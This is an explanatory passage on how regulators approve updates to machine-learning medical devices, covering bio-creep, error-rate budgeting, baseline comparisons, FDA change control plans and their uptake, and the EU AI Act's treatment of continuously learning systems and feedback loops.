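*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated policies for automatically approving a series of modifications. Simple policies that did not control the overall error rate regularly led to bio-creep, a gradual decline in accuracy over repeated approvals. Two policies that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful modifications. The simulations show that a plausible approval rule can make a device worse, but they do not measure how often this happens to real devices.

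One simple way to control the error rate is to divide a fixed error budget among the tests. The first test might have a 1.25 percent chance of wrongly passing a bad version and the second 0.625 percent, halving each time. The total then stays below 2.5 percent however many updates the manufacturer proposes, but later updates need stronger evidence. The tenth test would need about four times as many episodes as the ordinary 2.5 percent test to give an equally narrow interval. The two successful policies in the simulations use more elaborate forms of this budgeting.

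The guarantee also depends on the patient population staying the same, but a change in that population is often the reason for retraining. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and looks for approval policies that can cope with shifts.

### Comparison with a fixed version

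The most direct remedy for bio-creep is to compare every version with the original. If each version must stay within 2 points of the original's 90 percent, none may fall below 88 percent, however many updates there are. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent previous one, and its patient-monitor example sets the margin relative to the original. But the manufacturer proposes the acceptance limits, so FDA reviewers have to check which of the two versions the margin is measured from.

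US law sets a similar baseline for comparisons between products. A manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already authorised, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, the predicate must be the version from before any changes made under a plan. A competitor therefore can't start from a version that has already lost 2 points and lose 2 more. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

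A fixed baseline allows later updates to undo earlier improvements. If updates have raised the monitor's sensitivity to 95 percent, a new version at 89 percent still passes the comparison with the original. Also comparing each update with the version it replaces slows this decline, but sensitivity could still fall from 95 to 89 percent over three updates.

The original version's performance can also change. Suppose a hospital starts treating older patients, and the original version now detects only 84 percent of their episodes. A new version that detects 83 percent is within the margin, but it misses far more episodes than the FDA originally accepted. A plan therefore also needs an absolute minimum, and someone has to decide what to do if no available version reaches it.

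### How many devices have plans

Most manufacturers have not used the option. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 percent) had such a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found plans for 22 radiology devices cleared in 2025. These total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for all specialties over three years. The studies must have counted differently or made mistakes. Inconsistent records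 may be one cause, since the radiology review found discrepancies between the FDA's database and individual device summaries for 9 of 34 devices. Plans are uncommon by every count, but the exact share is uncertain.

Public summaries also vary in how much detail they give. Of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined, 90 percent had a published list of modifications, 83 percent a modification protocol, 74 percent a plan for notifying users and 72 percent an impact assessment. In the radiology review, the public documents for 34 devices scored an average of 5 out of 8 against the FDA's guidance. None described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the summaries. But a hospital reading only the summary can't tell how the manufacturer would discover that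 the device was getting worse.

Dabek and colleagues say the low use of plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that manufacturers have to foresee the changes when they first apply. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 paper on the European rules, says this is often impossible for innovative devices. Most medical networks therefore remain frozen, as in aviation. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and according to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation.

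### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act addresses continued learning in the law itself and applies the same rules to high-risk AI in many fields. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

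This resembles the FDA's plan, but with less guidance on what to write. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define the permitted changes. A provider might describe a change as "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy", which does not limit how the network may change. The FDA asks for the data, test method and acceptance limits for each change.

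Medical devices in Europe must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no matching definition of a substantial modification. A manufacturer could therefore plan a change in advance under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under the device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of these assessments often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static networks. The reform would add predetermined change control plans to the device rules. Regulators elsewhere may follow, because the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for adopting such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, August 2026).

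The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect future inputs. For example, suppose 100 patients start to become unstable and the patient monitor raises the alarm for 90. Staff treat them quickly, and 60 recover before their condition meets the hospital's written definition of instability. If the training data are labelled by that definition, those 60 correct alarms are counted as false, and retraining teaches the network not to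 raise the alarm for similar patients.

A non-inferiority test may not catch the mistake if its data come from the same hospital records. Those data contain the same wrong labels, so a network that ignores the 60 patients appears to have fewer false alarms and no loss of sensitivity. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in their reference answers are correlated with the device's errors. To check this, clinicians could review the original signals and treatment records of patients who recovered after an alarm, rather than relying on the final outcome alone.
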